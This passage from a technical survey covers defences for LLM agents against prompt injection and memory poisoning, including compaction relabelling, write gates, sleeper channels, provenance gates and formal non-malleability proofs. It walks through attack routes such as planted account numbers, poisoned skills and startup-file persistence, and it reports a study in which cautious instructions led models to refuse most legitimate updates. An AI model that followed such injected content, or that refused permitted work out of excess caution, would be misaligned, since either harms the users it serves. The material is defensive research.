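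*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, which introduced FIDES, describes a rule that treats arguments separately, requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message. The policies in its experiments did not check arguments, however. Fan and colleagues present FIDES as judging each call as a whole, and they compared against their own reimplementation of it on small test scenarios. Their results are better evidence for checking arguments separately than for a limit of FIDES.

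It is difficult to track where each value came from. FIDES can track the source of a hidden value because the model sees only the value's name. PACT lets the model read web pages and write arguments itself, so it has to infer each argument's source afterwards. It looks for matching text, applies rules and uses a language model for the remaining cases. On 20 real tools, it identified the source correctly 77.4% of the time and the argument's role 87.1% of the time.

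When Fan and colleagues supplied the correct labels, PACT made no errors on 17 test scenarios. When PACT had to infer the labels on AgentDojo, it blocked every attack on the three strongest models, which completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks, compared with 46.4% to 59.8% without a defence. But those models resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 attacks even without PACT, so this result is weak evidence of how inference errors affect security. In a separate test, when the researchers stopped tracking sources from one tool call to the next, PACT completed just as many legitimate tasks but blocked only 80% of the attacks.

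### Over-tainting

Security researchers call the spread of an untrusted label *tainting*. Over-tainting occurs when the label spreads so far that it blocks ordinary work, as with the variant of Biba's model described earlier. Suppose each of an agent's 20 steps has an independent 10% chance of reading untrusted content. The chance that the context is still trusted at the end is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. More than half of sessions are untrusted after seven steps, and a triage assistant's session becomes untrusted on the first step.

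Hiding untrusted content in variables delays this, but the agent then works from names and summaries, and each question to the quarantined model takes another call. In the FIDES experiments with all policy checks turned off, the ordinary agent did 23.7% better than FIDES when both used GPT-4o and 6.3% better when both used o1, the stronger model.

A developer can also drop the untrusted content from the context, or handle each issue in a fresh session, but the agent then loses whatever it learned from that content. A more selective method, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* attributes to Siddiqui and others, finds the messages that mattered to an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. The new answer needs only their labels because the model did not see the other messages, but the method adds work to every answer.

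Endorsement restores trust directly. A person can approve a blocked call, but may click through carelessly, as Willison predicted. A system could instead raise a document's label after a classifier finds no injection in it. This takes little effort, but if an attacker gets past the classifier, the system will treat the attacker's text as trusted. The decision also depends once more on a model's judgement of the words, which the labels were meant to avoid.

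### Wrong labels at the source

Propagation preserves the label that data starts with, even if that label is wrong. For example, FIDES treats user messages as trusted, so when a maintainer pastes a stranger's error report into the chat, FIDES does not restrict it, though it would if the assistant had fetched the same report from the tracker.

Microsoft has published two different defaults for tools without a label. According to its May 2026 announcement, the framework treats such a tool as trusted and public. According to its documentation, the tool's output is untrusted and public. A developer would need to check which one applies to the installed version, because under the first default one forgotten label lets a stranger's text reach every tool. The second default is safer but protects only integrity, so if an unlabelled tool returns passwords, the runtime still treats them as public and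 may let the agent post them.

Other designs default to low integrity. Maloyan and Namiot treat untagged data as untrusted, and *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which records the sources of each argument, treats any source it cannot identify as adversarial. This is safer, but it blocks work whenever a developer leaves data unlabelled.

Tool descriptions are another weak point. FIDES, like CapLite, trusts them, so a dishonest description reaches the planner without making the context untrusted. Maloyan and Namiot do label tool descriptions, but they give inputs that the owner installed the owner's own tag. A tool that the owner only downloaded is therefore misleadingly labeled as if the owner had written it.

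Labels can also be too broad. Microsoft worked with GitHub on a server that labels what an agent retrieves. The server marks files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. A private repository may still contain a customer's message or code copied from elsewhere, and the label would mark both as trusted. In the triage example, the label instead marks too much as untrusted. It covers the whole issue, including the author's name, although GitHub has authenticated the author.

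*PIPES* (2026) divides a tool's response into smaller units and labels each according to the best evidence available. This is the authenticated sender if there is one, otherwise the type of source, and failing that the tool the response came from. These labels come from fixed rules, but PIPES then uses a language model to check whether each unit complies with them, so its final decision is less certain than a fixed check.

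### When a summary takes the user's place

A runtime can also attach a false label partway through a session. When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read, the runtime compacts it by replacing the earlier turns with a model-written summary. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) examined two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded, the runtime inserted the summary as a user message. The summary mixes the user's words with text from documents and attackers, but the runtime labels all of it as coming from the user.

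This matters for defences that derive permissions from the user's request. Progent, for example, has a model write a policy from the latest user message, listing the permitted tools and limiting their arguments. Suppose a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because answering the question does not require one. But if the summary produced by compaction lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, Progent treats the summary as the user's request and permits the payment.

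Fei and colleagues isolated the effect of the label by giving Progent the same summaries in two positions. The resulting policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when the summary was a user message and in none of 28 when it was a tool result. In a larger test, the attacker's action succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 with no defence.

Progent's own integrations derive one policy per session, and a later summary cannot change it. Fei and colleagues instead had Progent derive a new policy for each request, because agents with a fixed policy completed the user's second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 with new policies. Their attack therefore applies to agents that handle several requests in a session, and less to Progent as released.

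A summarizing model can warn of a likely injection, and stronger models often do. Two recent OpenAI models flagged the attacker's account number in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it when it came with an instruction, but they mostly did not flag it when the attacker wrote it as ordinary data. In one test, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what was in a notice, which gave a different account number but no instruction to use it. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies derived from the summary allowed payment to the account in the notice in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies derived from the user's own words never allowed it. CaMeL, which Fei and colleagues describe as attaching authority to values rather than to the request, let the attacker's action through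 in 3 of 36 banking cases after compaction.

Their remedy gives the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The runtime attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and copies the message unchanged through every compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but the policy writer receives only the user's messages, complete and in order. If a message is missing, altered or out of place, the policy permits nothing. In 40 attacked sessions, 7 attacks succeeded without this gate and none succeeded with it, although the agent still read the summary. When the summary was delivered as a tool result, the agent completed 19 of the 40 user tasks with the gate and 18 without it, so the gate did not measurably reduce task completion. Without compaction, the agent completed 27.

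OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex in October 2026. The Codex reviewer, which checks actions against what the user authorized, now attributes compaction summaries to the assistant. When Fei and colleagues rewrote stored summaries to claim that the user had a payment pending, the earlier version approved 5 of the attacker's 33 calls and the new one approved none. Fei and colleagues' own version of this rule failed when an attacker replayed old messages through a session file that the agent could write to. The cryptographic tags and the check on order caught those replays.

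Microsoft is considering letting labels weaken at compaction to reduce over-tainting. The rent test shows that this is dangerous because a summary can keep an attacker's account number but lose the fact that it came from a notice. Under the propagation rule, a summary keeps the labels of everything it summarizes. Fei and colleagues' gate avoids some of the resulting restrictions by keeping the user's words separate, but it also counts pasted text as the user's. When a user asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, the user's words don't identify the correct account, so the runtime has to authenticate the notice.

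## Refusing untrusted writes to policy, identity and capability stores

A label on the context lasts only as long as the session. If the triage assistant reads a stranger's issue and then edits its own settings file, the next session starts with a clean context and loads the edited file as trusted. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes this failure as an untrusted observation becoming trusted state. The write gate prevents it for the three protected stores by refusing the edit while the label still shows that a stranger's text came before it.

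### The gate, step by step

Published designs differ in their details, but a write gate needs five steps:

1. The runtime intercepts the tool call before it has any effect.
2. The runtime identifies which store the call would change, if any. It resolves the real file path first, because a link in an ordinary folder can point to the settings file.
3. It lists every input that could have influenced the call. Since the runtime can't see inside the model, the safe list is everything in the context, plus any stored notes or files the call draws on.
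4. It looks up the label of each input. An input without a label counts as untrusted.
5. It allows the write only if every input is trusted, or if the owner has approved exactly this write. Otherwise it refuses and returns an error to the model.

Suppose a maintainer asks the triage assistant to add a folder to the list it may write to. In a fresh session the only inputs are the system prompt and the request, so the write goes through. If the assistant has already read an issue, the gate blocks the same request, even if the issue was harmless. The maintainer can then approve the change separately, edit the file by hand or start a new session. This extra step is a much greater burden for skills that an agent revises every day than for settings that rarely change.

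A more precise version of step 3 would refuse fewer writes. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate for tool calls that rely on stored memories. The gate traces each argument to the memories behind it, using explicit pointers where they exist and otherwise matching the argument against the memories' metadata. If several memories match, it keeps them all and applies the least trusted label, so a memory the user has confirmed can't make an unrelated address from an outside source more trusted. However, the gate could miss a match and overlook an attacker's influence, which can't happen when the check covers the whole context.

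### Why code makes the decision

A developer could instead tell the model to protect its own files. Wang and colleagues tested this on OpenClaw by instructing the agent to be cautious about changing its memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. They sent it malicious updates and a matched set of legitimate ones, such as a refund policy or a contact's details.

| Share of updates written | Malicious, no instruction | Malicious, with instruction | Legitimate, no instruction | Legitimate, with instruction |
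|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 10.0% |

The instruction made the models less likely to write anything. Sonnet 4.5 accepted malicious updates slightly more often than legitimate ones. Newer models may distinguish the two better. The test was also unusually hard because both kinds of update arrived over the owner's Telegram channel, so a gate that checks labels would have allowed both.

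*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) objects to set-ups that let the attacker write through the user's channel, since an agent has little reason to refuse what looks like its owner's request to edit a file. Its attacker can act only through content such as emails, web pages and files. The benchmark's 330 cases target OpenClaw's instruction file, memory, user profile, persona and skills. In tests of seven agent runtimes and four models, most combinations of runtime and model still failed more than half the time. These failure rates include both attacks that plant text in a store and attacks that start from text already planted there, so they do not measure the write step alone.

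When the attacker has to use an outside channel, the label provides information to the runtime that the text may not contain. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network manual that describes re-entering passwords at a certain web address as standard procedure. The manual contains no command and reads like any other, so a model or classifier that judges the wording has little evidence of an attack. Each of the four injection detectors tested in the paper caught fewer attacks of this kind than attacks with explicit commands. A rule based on labels depends only on the fact that the manual came from outside.

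This works only if the model cannot change the label. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, the model may write remarks about a memory's origin into the memory itself, but the gate reads only metadata that the platform keeps. Describing a stranger's claim as confirmed by the user in a summary therefore does not affect the gate's decision.

### Four channels and nine weaknesses

A gate is useful only if every write passes through it. Dash and colleagues identify four channels by which agents write to long-term memory. They count skills as a kind of memory, so one of these channels writes directly to the capability store.

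- **Explicit command.** Text the agent reads tells it to remember something, and the agent stores it as instructed.
- **Standing policy.** The system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and the model decides which incoming content qualifies.
- **Compaction.** The context fills up or the session ends, and the model's summary of the session goes into lasting memory.
- **Experience turned into a skill.** The agent completes an unfamiliar task or recovers from an error, and writes the steps down as a procedure to reuse.

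A filter that looks for phrases like "remember this" covers only part of the first channel. In one class of attack, a document tells the agent to save a false exemption the next time the user says "yes" or "ok". The agent then asks the user an ordinary question, and the user's answer triggers the write. A gate that checked only the latest message would find the user's trusted reply and miss the document, which a list of every input would include.

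Dash and colleagues trace these channels to nine weaknesses in models, prompts and system design.

| Level | Weakness | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Cannot reliably separate instructions from data | Explicit command |
| Model | Cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from | Standing policy, compaction |
| Prompt | Vague rule about what to save | Standing policy |
| Prompt | Compaction prompt does not separate trusted from untrusted sources | Compaction |
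| System | No check between the decision to save and storage | Explicit command, standing policy, compaction |
| System | All sources share one context | Explicit command, standing policy, compaction |
| System | Outsiders can trigger compaction by supplying long text | Compaction |
| System | No check on new skills | Experience turned into a skill |
| System | Automatic revision builds on a poisoned skill | Experience turned into a skill |

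A write gate adds the two missing checks, one on storage and one on new skills. It doesn't fix the model's two weaknesses, but it makes them less damaging because a confused model can only request a write. The gate is so strict because any source in the shared context may have influenced the request.

Some agents, such as Hermes Agent, automatically revise a skill after using it and treat each step that ran without an error as proven. If an attacker got one step into the original version, later steps can come to depend on it. The gate therefore has to treat each revision as a new write and count the old version among that revision's inputs. Otherwise the attacker's step would become part of a trusted procedure after a few successful runs.

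### Writes that bypass the memory tool

An agent with a shell can change a protected store without calling a tool meant for that, by redirecting a command's output into the settings file. Checking the command's text helps only partly. Bouras and colleagues note that an approved test command also imports and runs the project's own modules, which can do anything the process is allowed to do. They therefore sandbox the process as well as checking the command.

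Scheduled jobs are part of the capability store, but the scheduler usually runs outside the agent. Once a job exists, it runs without another tool call, so checking the agent's later calls would not stop it. Files that other programs read pose the same problem. Maloyan and Namiot sketch a case in which the owner asks the agent to follow a guide to configuring the command line, and the guide's author has added an extra line for the shell's startup file. That line runs the next time the owner opens a terminal, without the agent. A gate that protects only the agent's own folder would miss this write.

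A sandboxed session can also affect sessions outside the sandbox. OpenClaw can run group-chat sessions in a container, separate from the owner's main session. If the owner enables a non-default setting that makes the shared workspace writable, a skill created at a group member's request is saved in the folder from which the main session loads its skills.

### Sleeper channels

Maloyan and Namiot call this family of attacks *sleeper channels*. Untrusted content enters through one surface, such as email, and leaves something in the agent's persistent state. Later, a harmless event triggers it, often on another surface, with no further action by the attacker.

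They classify the attacks along two axes. One is where the influence persists: in the session's context, long-term memory, a skill the agent wrote, a file or a scheduled job. The other is how far the effect is from the point of entry:

- the same surface and session;
- the same surface in a later session;
- a different channel;
- a different person, such as one of the owner's contacts;
- a different execution context, such as the scheduler or the owner's terminal.

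This gives a grid of 25 cells, some of which are impossible. They say earlier research covered two: ordinary injection within a session, and poisoned memory that takes effect in a later session on the same surface. They add four scenarios, involving a skill, a memory, a startup file and a scheduled job. In the last two, the attack takes effect outside the agent, so the agent's runtime has its last chance to stop it at the write.

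### The provenance gate in detail

Maloyan and Namiot's gate checks the source tags behind *consequential actions*, which they define as actions that have effects beyond the agent's process or session, or that change something another party will later read. Their fixed list of these actions includes sending messages, writing files outside a scratch area, creating or running skills, editing the scheduler, and changing the system prompt or startup files. The gate refuses any unlisted action that changes state, so a new tool stays blocked until a developer classifies it.

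For each action *a*, the runtime builds a causal set. This contains everything that has appeared in the context since the session began, the resolved arguments and the text of the tool call itself. If the runtime can't list all of it, for example because a skill ran somewhere it can't observe, it refuses. Let *S(a)* be all the source tags behind the causal set, and *T* the tags the owner trusts. The gate allows a listed action only when every input has a known origin and

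*S(a)* ⊆ *T*, or the owner has approved *a*.

Approval has to refer to one exact action, or the agent could ask permission for something harmless and then do something else. The runtime therefore computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the action changes:

*d(a)* = *H*(kind of action, causal set, arguments, target, owner's device),

where *H* is the hash function SHA-256. It does this after filling in defaults and expanding aliases, so the fingerprint covers what will actually run. Because the causal set is included, an approval stops matching if another document enters the context before the action runs.

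The owner's approval contains the digest, an expiry time, the approver's identity and a single-use random number. Without that number, one approval would permit the same payment or message repeatedly until it expired. The runtime accepts approvals only from the owner's separate device and verifies the signature itself, so text in the context that imitates an approval has no effect.

The owner can still approve the wrong thing, especially when the details are long. Maloyan and Namiot propose displaying the full action but acknowledge that people will sometimes misread it. Before a sensitive call, the interpreter in *PerMIT* (2026) shows the exact bytes of each argument that needs review and also where they came from. If the owner rejects one, the review stops. A maintainer who sees an unfamiliar address marked as coming from an email is more likely to notice the problem than one who is asked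 only whether to create a job.

The design needs ten hooks in the runtime. Half maintain the records and never refuse anything, while the other half decide.

| Hook | What it does | In the published adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming message | Attaches the source tag | Yes |
| Memory write | Passes tags on to the note | Yes |
| Memory retrieval | Adds the note to the causal set | Yes |
| Skill or plugin creation | Passes tags on to the skill | No |
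| Skill or plugin loading | Records what was loaded | No |
| Tool call | Decides, including on creating and running skills | Yes |
| Shell command | Decides | No |
| File write outside the scratch area | Decides, including on settings, system prompt and startup files | No |
| Scheduled job | Decides | Yes |
| Outgoing message or network request | Decides | No |

The adapter connects its five hooks only around OpenClaw's scheduler, and its tests use stand-ins for OpenClaw's functions. The file-write hook, which would protect the policy and identity stores, exists only as a specification. Maloyan and Namiot prove that, if seven assumptions about the runtime hold, the full design never lets an untrusted action through without approval. They have published a plan for measuring attack success and lost utility in a later study.

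### The emailed health check

In the health-check scenario, the owner asks for a job and a stranger's email supplies the web address. With an ordinary permission check but no gate, the scheduler runs the job every day and sends its output to the attacker.

OpenClaw already restricts the scheduling tool to the owner. Under its own terms, that rule correctly allows the call, because the owner did ask for the job. The rule checks who made the request but not who supplied the destination address. The tool accepts any ordinary web address, so nothing else in the call looks wrong. A stricter rule about who may schedule jobs would block this call only if it also stopped the owner from scheduling it.

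The provenance gate refuses the call because the causal set includes the saved note, which still carries the email sender's tag. The refusal lists the sender as the reason. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, the adapter blocked this call and allowed a job that depended only on the owner's input.

The gate can't determine whether the health check is harmful. It would also refuse if the tip came from a helpful colleague whom the owner had not listed as trusted. The owner would then have to look at the address and decide, a step the original attack avoids.

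### Storing a claim without giving it authority

In this design, the memory-write hook never refuses a write. The agent may remember the tip, and the gate acts only when the note influences a consequential action. This suits memory better than the write gate does, because an agent that saved nothing from outside would lose much of the benefit of memory.

In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) build a memory system on this distinction. They first measured how much authority a memory has just by being present. When they put a plausible writing convention into an agent's memory, the agent followed it in 14 of 30 office tasks, although no user had asked for it. A contrary user instruction reduced this to 0, and a contrary rule in memory reduced it to 4. Both remedies require someone to foresee the unwanted behaviour.

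ZoneClaw divides the stored files into three zones. The policy zone holds rules that no part of the agent can change. The trusted zone holds facts that the user has confirmed or that the agent has checked against approved sources. Claims from outside go into the untrusted zone, along with their source. Four roles then share the work:

- an observer reads outside content and records claims in the untrusted zone, but can't act on the world;
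- a planner and an executor do the user's tasks without looking at the untrusted zone;
- a gatekeeper compares a claim with the policy and trusted zones and alone may promote it.

Across four attack scenarios and four models, attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials on ordinary OpenClaw and in 6 of 480 with ZoneClaw. ZoneClaw completed the user's task in 458 of its 480 trials. The attackers' claims usually stayed in the untrusted zone and had no effect.

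The prototype enforces the zones by giving each role its own context and list of tools, without enforcement by the operating system. The results therefore show how the agent behaves when each role stays within its limits, but provide little evidence about an attacker who breaks out of one. Promotion also requires judging whether a claim fits what the agent already trusts. The attacker can't write to that trusted material, but a false claim that contradicts nothing in it might still pass. Some such judgement is probably unavoidable for memory, but a list of writable directories doesn't need it because the owner can make the change directly.

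### Who may change a persona

Identity files mix harmless text with text that carries authority. A company may want to let staff adjust an assistant's tone every week without approval, but not change which payments it can start. *Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) describes an architecture for this situation, developed in a pilot at a financial firm.

The design divides an agent's identity into two layers. Staff can freely edit the surface persona, which consists of instructions, tone and self-presentation. The core identity contains the agent's name, the limits of its role and the list of procedures it may start, and any change to this layer requires approval. The persona is kept in a loosely governed part of the system, while the procedures run in a strictly governed part that keeps an audit record. The two parts communicate through a checkpoint that denies anything outside its defined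 channels.

The persona refers to procedures by identifier and holds no copy of them, so editing the persona can't change what a procedure does. When someone wants to move material from a personal workspace into the organization's shared one, the system creates a work order, which always starts as pending. If the order is approved, the system copies the material and records its source.

Under this design, an attacker who can edit the persona can't add a procedure to the agent's list. The attacker can still change how the agent words its requests, and Xi acknowledges that someone could persuade the agent to start a procedure it is allowed to use. Xi presents the design as a way to organize governance, not as a security architecture.

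The split also depends on sorting records by what they can cause. The false trusted contact that Wang and colleagues planted in OpenClaw's USER.md looks like profile information, but it determines where private data may go. Trusted contacts would therefore have to belong to the core layer, even though they are stored beside the owner's preferences.

### Why L3M's agents cannot grant themselves authority

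*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar separation to all three stores. L3M is an Amazon runtime written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. It keeps an agent's state as branches in Git, the version-control system, and controls who may write to each branch.

An agent's permissions, called its grant, are stored on a branch that the agent never writes to. Its file tools refuse any path in the runtime's own directory, which holds a copy of the grant. A person issues the first grant. An agent can start a child agent and give it a grant, but the runtime refuses any request that exceeds the parent's grant. No agent can issue a grant to itself. If a project file says that the agent may push to the main branch, the model may treat this as true and try to push, but the attempt fails because the grant hasn't changed.

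L3M has a different rule for personas, the shared sets of instructions, personality notes and memories that go at the top of the system prompt. Only a person can publish a new version of a persona, because it is the most privileged text an agent reads. But each agent works from its own copy, which it may edit freely, so an injected instruction could survive in that copy and return the next time the agent starts. The instruction would not spread to other agents unless a person published it, and it could not widen the agent's grant.

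L3M lets agents add new tools to the capability store, whereas a strict write gate would refuse these additions after any contact with untrusted text. The agent writes each tool as a short Lean program whose type lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The runtime checks the program before loading it and gives it only permissions the agent already holds. A hijacked agent can still write a harmful tool, but that tool can't do anything the agent couldn't have done directly.

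L3M also covers Makefiles, which list the commands a build program runs to build software. An agent that can edit a Makefile could have that program run anything, so a person must read the file and approve it with a command that agents can't use. The command records a hash of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. Any later edit to these changes the hash, and the runtime refuses to run the Makefile until someone approves it again. Like Maloyan and Namiot's digest, the approval depends on the exact contents, but it remains valid for as long as those contents stay the same.

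These protections have an exception. A person can give an agent a grant called `wild`, which includes a shell with no sandbox. The agent could edit its own grant from that shell, and the only safeguard is a review of the command. The agent and a second model conduct this review, and it reaches a person only if the two disagree.

Eisenach and colleagues measured how the restrictions affected performance on 37 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, using the same model throughout. With a shell and no review, L3M solved 41.7% of tasks within three attempts. Without a shell, and with only tools whose effects were reversible or limited in advance, it solved 27.0%. Claude Code with its permission checks turned off solved 59.5%, though L3M's developers had not yet tuned their system. They did not test any of these configurations against injection attacks.

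### Permissions as objects instead of names

Most agents have ambient authority, meaning that they can act on a file just by naming it. An attacker who gets the model to write a different name can redirect the action, as happened with Hardy's compiler. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that grants access to one object.

L3M applies this remedy inside its own code. Each permission is a value, called a token, that only one module can create, and every operation on files or the network requires one. A tool that tries to make its own token does not compile. But a language model can output only text, so the runtime has to convert a name written by the model into an action. With tokens, that name can select something within an existing permission but can't create a new permission.

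CapScope, the coding-agent system built by Bouras and colleagues, enforces the same limit more simply, with a table of permitted effects. Each entry allows one kind of action (reading, writing or executing) within a set scope, such as a directory or a list of commands. The model still names files as strings, so Bouras and colleagues call CapScope a reference monitor rather than an object-capability system. Its security depends on interpreting those strings correctly, so it resolves links in file paths and splits compound commands before checking them.

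The system fixes permissions before an attacker can influence them. At the start of a task, a model reads only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and proposes the permissions the task will need. Ordinary code validates the proposal and freezes it as an upper limit before the agent opens any file. When the main agent delegates work, each sub-agent receives its own set of permissions, which can't exceed that limit.

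Separate permission sets matter because one agent's legitimate permission may be what an attacker needs. In the example with the false notice about a signing key, one sub-agent runs the tests and reads the notice, while another repairs the source code. A single policy for the whole task has to allow source edits, so it lets the first sub-agent replace the key. CapScope gives permission to edit the source only to the second sub-agent.

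Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs, with injected text in five different places. Each arrangement had 75 runs.

| Arrangement | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| General list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

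The list of forbidden actions barely helped because the injected requests were for ordinary project work, such as running a local utility. CapScope was slower partly because the model often kept trying after a refusal. Two of CapScope's seven repair failures occurred because the initial proposal omitted permission to edit the source. The experiment used one small model and one fixed request per task, so the difference between the arrangements is more informative than the exact rates.

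All three successful attacks under CapScope came through AGENTS.md, an instruction file that the main agent reads. Bouras and colleagues explain that a sub-agent can receive a broader permission than it needs, or that injected text can influence how the main agent describes a subtask, and therefore which permissions the sub-agent gets. CapScope doesn't track whether injected text influenced a permission request. A provenance check on delegation could catch such requests, but a strict check would also block ordinary delegation, because the main agent has nearly always read part of the repository before delegating.

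## What has been proved, and on which assumptions

A proof can cover every attack that a formal model allows, including ones nobody has thought of, while a test of CapScope or any other gate covers only the attacks someone tried. Several designs for labels and write gates come with proofs, but each proof holds only for a runtime that meets its assumptions.

### Laundering and malleability

Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* proves results about agents that remember things between sessions. In the paper's opening example, a web page tells an agent to email out the customer list when backups come up. The agent saves a note about the page in its own words. When the user asks about backups weeks later, the agent recalls what looks like its own harmless note and sends the list.

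Louck calls this *laundering*, a change that hides where an item came from but keeps its effect on the agent. It can happen in three ways:

- **The agent's own summary.** The agent rewrites the attacker's text, so the wording looks innocent and the link to the source disappears.
- **A trusted tool's echo.** A trusted tool returns content that the attacker supplied.
- **Manufactured agreement.** The attacker plants several items that make the same claim, so that they seem to confirm one another.

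*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* similarly defines the problem as an unauthorized gain in authority when an agent condenses what it has read, which can happen even after a filter has removed every explicit instruction. It can also happen without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) fed an agent's log of its own actions back into its history for three rounds. The model that maintained the agent's memory then created 171 permission records that cited only those log lines, compared with 4 in a control.

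To state the problem formally, let a defence *D* give each stored item *x* one of three labels, ordered untrusted < agent < trusted. Let *τ* be any sequence of the three kinds of laundering. The defence is *malleable* if for some item and some sequence

*D*(*τ*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*),

so that laundering alone raises the label. It is non-malleable if *D*(*τ*(*x*)) ≤ *D*(*x*) for every item and every sequence. A detector that judges wording is malleable because a paraphrase changes the wording. A defence that relies on a recorded link between a note and its source is malleable if a summary can break the link.

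### How TMA-NM decides

Louck's own design, TMA-NM, has four mechanisms:

1. **Origin binding.** When an item enters memory, the runtime records its channel and sets its authority. Items from the user or a trusted tool may support an action, and the agent's own notes may only inform its answers. Untrusted items have no authority, though an answer may mention them along with their source.
2. **Propagation.** Anything derived from untrusted material stays untrusted. The runtime can't see inside a tool, so it trusts a tool's output only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs were trusted.
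3. **Elevation.** An untrusted value may drive an action if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user authorizes that exact action. The user's authorization is a single-use token that covers the tool, the value, the amount and the time.
4. **Logging.** The runtime chains its decisions together with hashes, so later edits to the record are detectable. The log helps auditors but doesn't block anything.

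Before a consequential action, the runtime picks out the value *v* that matters for security, such as the payee. It then finds *U*, the retrieved untrusted items that push the agent towards *v*, and *C*, the independent trusted sources that confirm *v*. It allows the action if

*U* = ∅, or |*C*| ≥ 2, or the user has authorized this exact action,

and otherwise refuses.

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices, and an email arrives saying that a supplier has changed banks. The agent saves a note with the new account number. A month later, an employee asks it to pay the supplier, and it proposes a payment to the new account. The new number is *v*, and *U* contains the note. The company's supplier registry still lists the old account, so *C* is empty and the runtime refuses the payment. Two more emails with the same number would enlarge *U* but not *C*. Adding a line to the email saying that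 the finance department had checked the number would make no difference either, because the runtime counts only origins.

If the supplier really has changed accounts, the registry and the bank's confirmation service may both list the new account by then, and the payment goes through. If only the registry lists it, the runtime prompts the user. Louck counts two sources as independent only if they have separate identities, separate administrators and no shared upstream data. The last condition is the hardest to check. If a clerk updated the registry from the same fraudulent email, the registry's confirmation would be worthless, but the runtime might not detect this.

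The rule also allows the payment if the runtime fails to connect the note with the account number, because *U* is then empty. Maloyan and Namiot's gate avoids this mistake by counting everything in the context, but it blocks more legitimate actions. In Louck's main benchmark, the runtime reads the value directly from the structured tool call. One supporting study used text matching instead, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. An attacker could also split an account number across several notes and let the model assemble it. TMA-NM tracks the pieces if they pass through a tool, but not if the model joins them in its context.

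### The three theorems and how Louck checked them

Louck described the system in TLA+, a language for modelling a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A program called TLC then enumerated every state the model could reach. The security property, *Sec*, says that no item of untrusted origin authorizes a consequential action unless at least *k* independent trusted sources confirm it or the user gives a fresh authorization. The theorems are:

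- **T1, insufficiency.** If a gate decides from an item's content, or from a source link that depends on the content, it is malleable and the system can reach a state that violates *Sec*. TLC's counterexample has three steps: store an untrusted item, paraphrase it, act on it.
- **T2, necessity.** If the runtime doesn't record origins when it writes items, the system can reach a state that violates *Sec*.
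- **T3, sufficiency.** If authority follows origin, and rises only through *k* independent trusted sources or a fresh authorization, then *D*(*τ*(*x*)) ≤ *D*(*x*) and *Sec* holds in every reachable state.

TLC checked these claims for a model with three memory slots, up to two sessions and *k* = 2. For T3 the model had 3,270 reachable states.

Taken literally, T1 is too broad, because a gate that refuses everything trivially decides from content but never violates *Sec*. The theorem is really about gates that let innocent-looking items act, and its model assumes that a paraphrase always makes an item look innocent. A gate that refuses whenever the source link is missing stops the three-step attack, but Louck found that a trusted tool's echo can still get past it.

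Real agents have far more than three memories. To extend T3 to them, Louck uses an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. TLC began from every state that satisfies the condition, including states the system can never reach, and confirmed that each possible step preserves it. The extension from there to any number of memories and sessions is a hand argument about the four kinds of step:

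- writing only fills an empty slot;
- paraphrasing changes only the content and source links, which the gate never reads;
- elevation requires the independent trusted sources;
- acting requires exactly the condition that *Sec* states.

None of this depends on the number of slots or sessions, so the invariant should hold for any number of them. No proof assistant has checked this last step.

The gate's rule is the same condition that *Sec* states, so T3 mainly shows that the model contains no other route to an action, such as a step that changes a label. It can't show that a real runtime labels items correctly or reads the right value from a call. Louck also tested the code exhaustively on 120 configurations and 64 sets of confirming sources, which at least connects the model to the implementation.

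*PerMIT* proves its main theorems for runs of any length in Lean, the proof-checking language that L3M also uses. Under its *Action Integrity* theorem, every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a byte-for-byte match for a value the user approved for that tool. Approvals are reusable, so an account number approved for one payment remains approved for later ones, whereas a TMA-NM token covers a single payment of a stated amount.

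### Robust declassification and transparent endorsement

Louck presents TMA-NM as an application of nonmalleable information flow, which *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) developed for ordinary programs. The name comes from cryptography, where an attacker can turn a malleable ciphertext into one that encrypts a related value. Useful programs must sometimes release a secret (*declassification*) or treat an outsider's input as trusted (*endorsement*), and the theory combines two rules that limit how an attacker can exploit either step.

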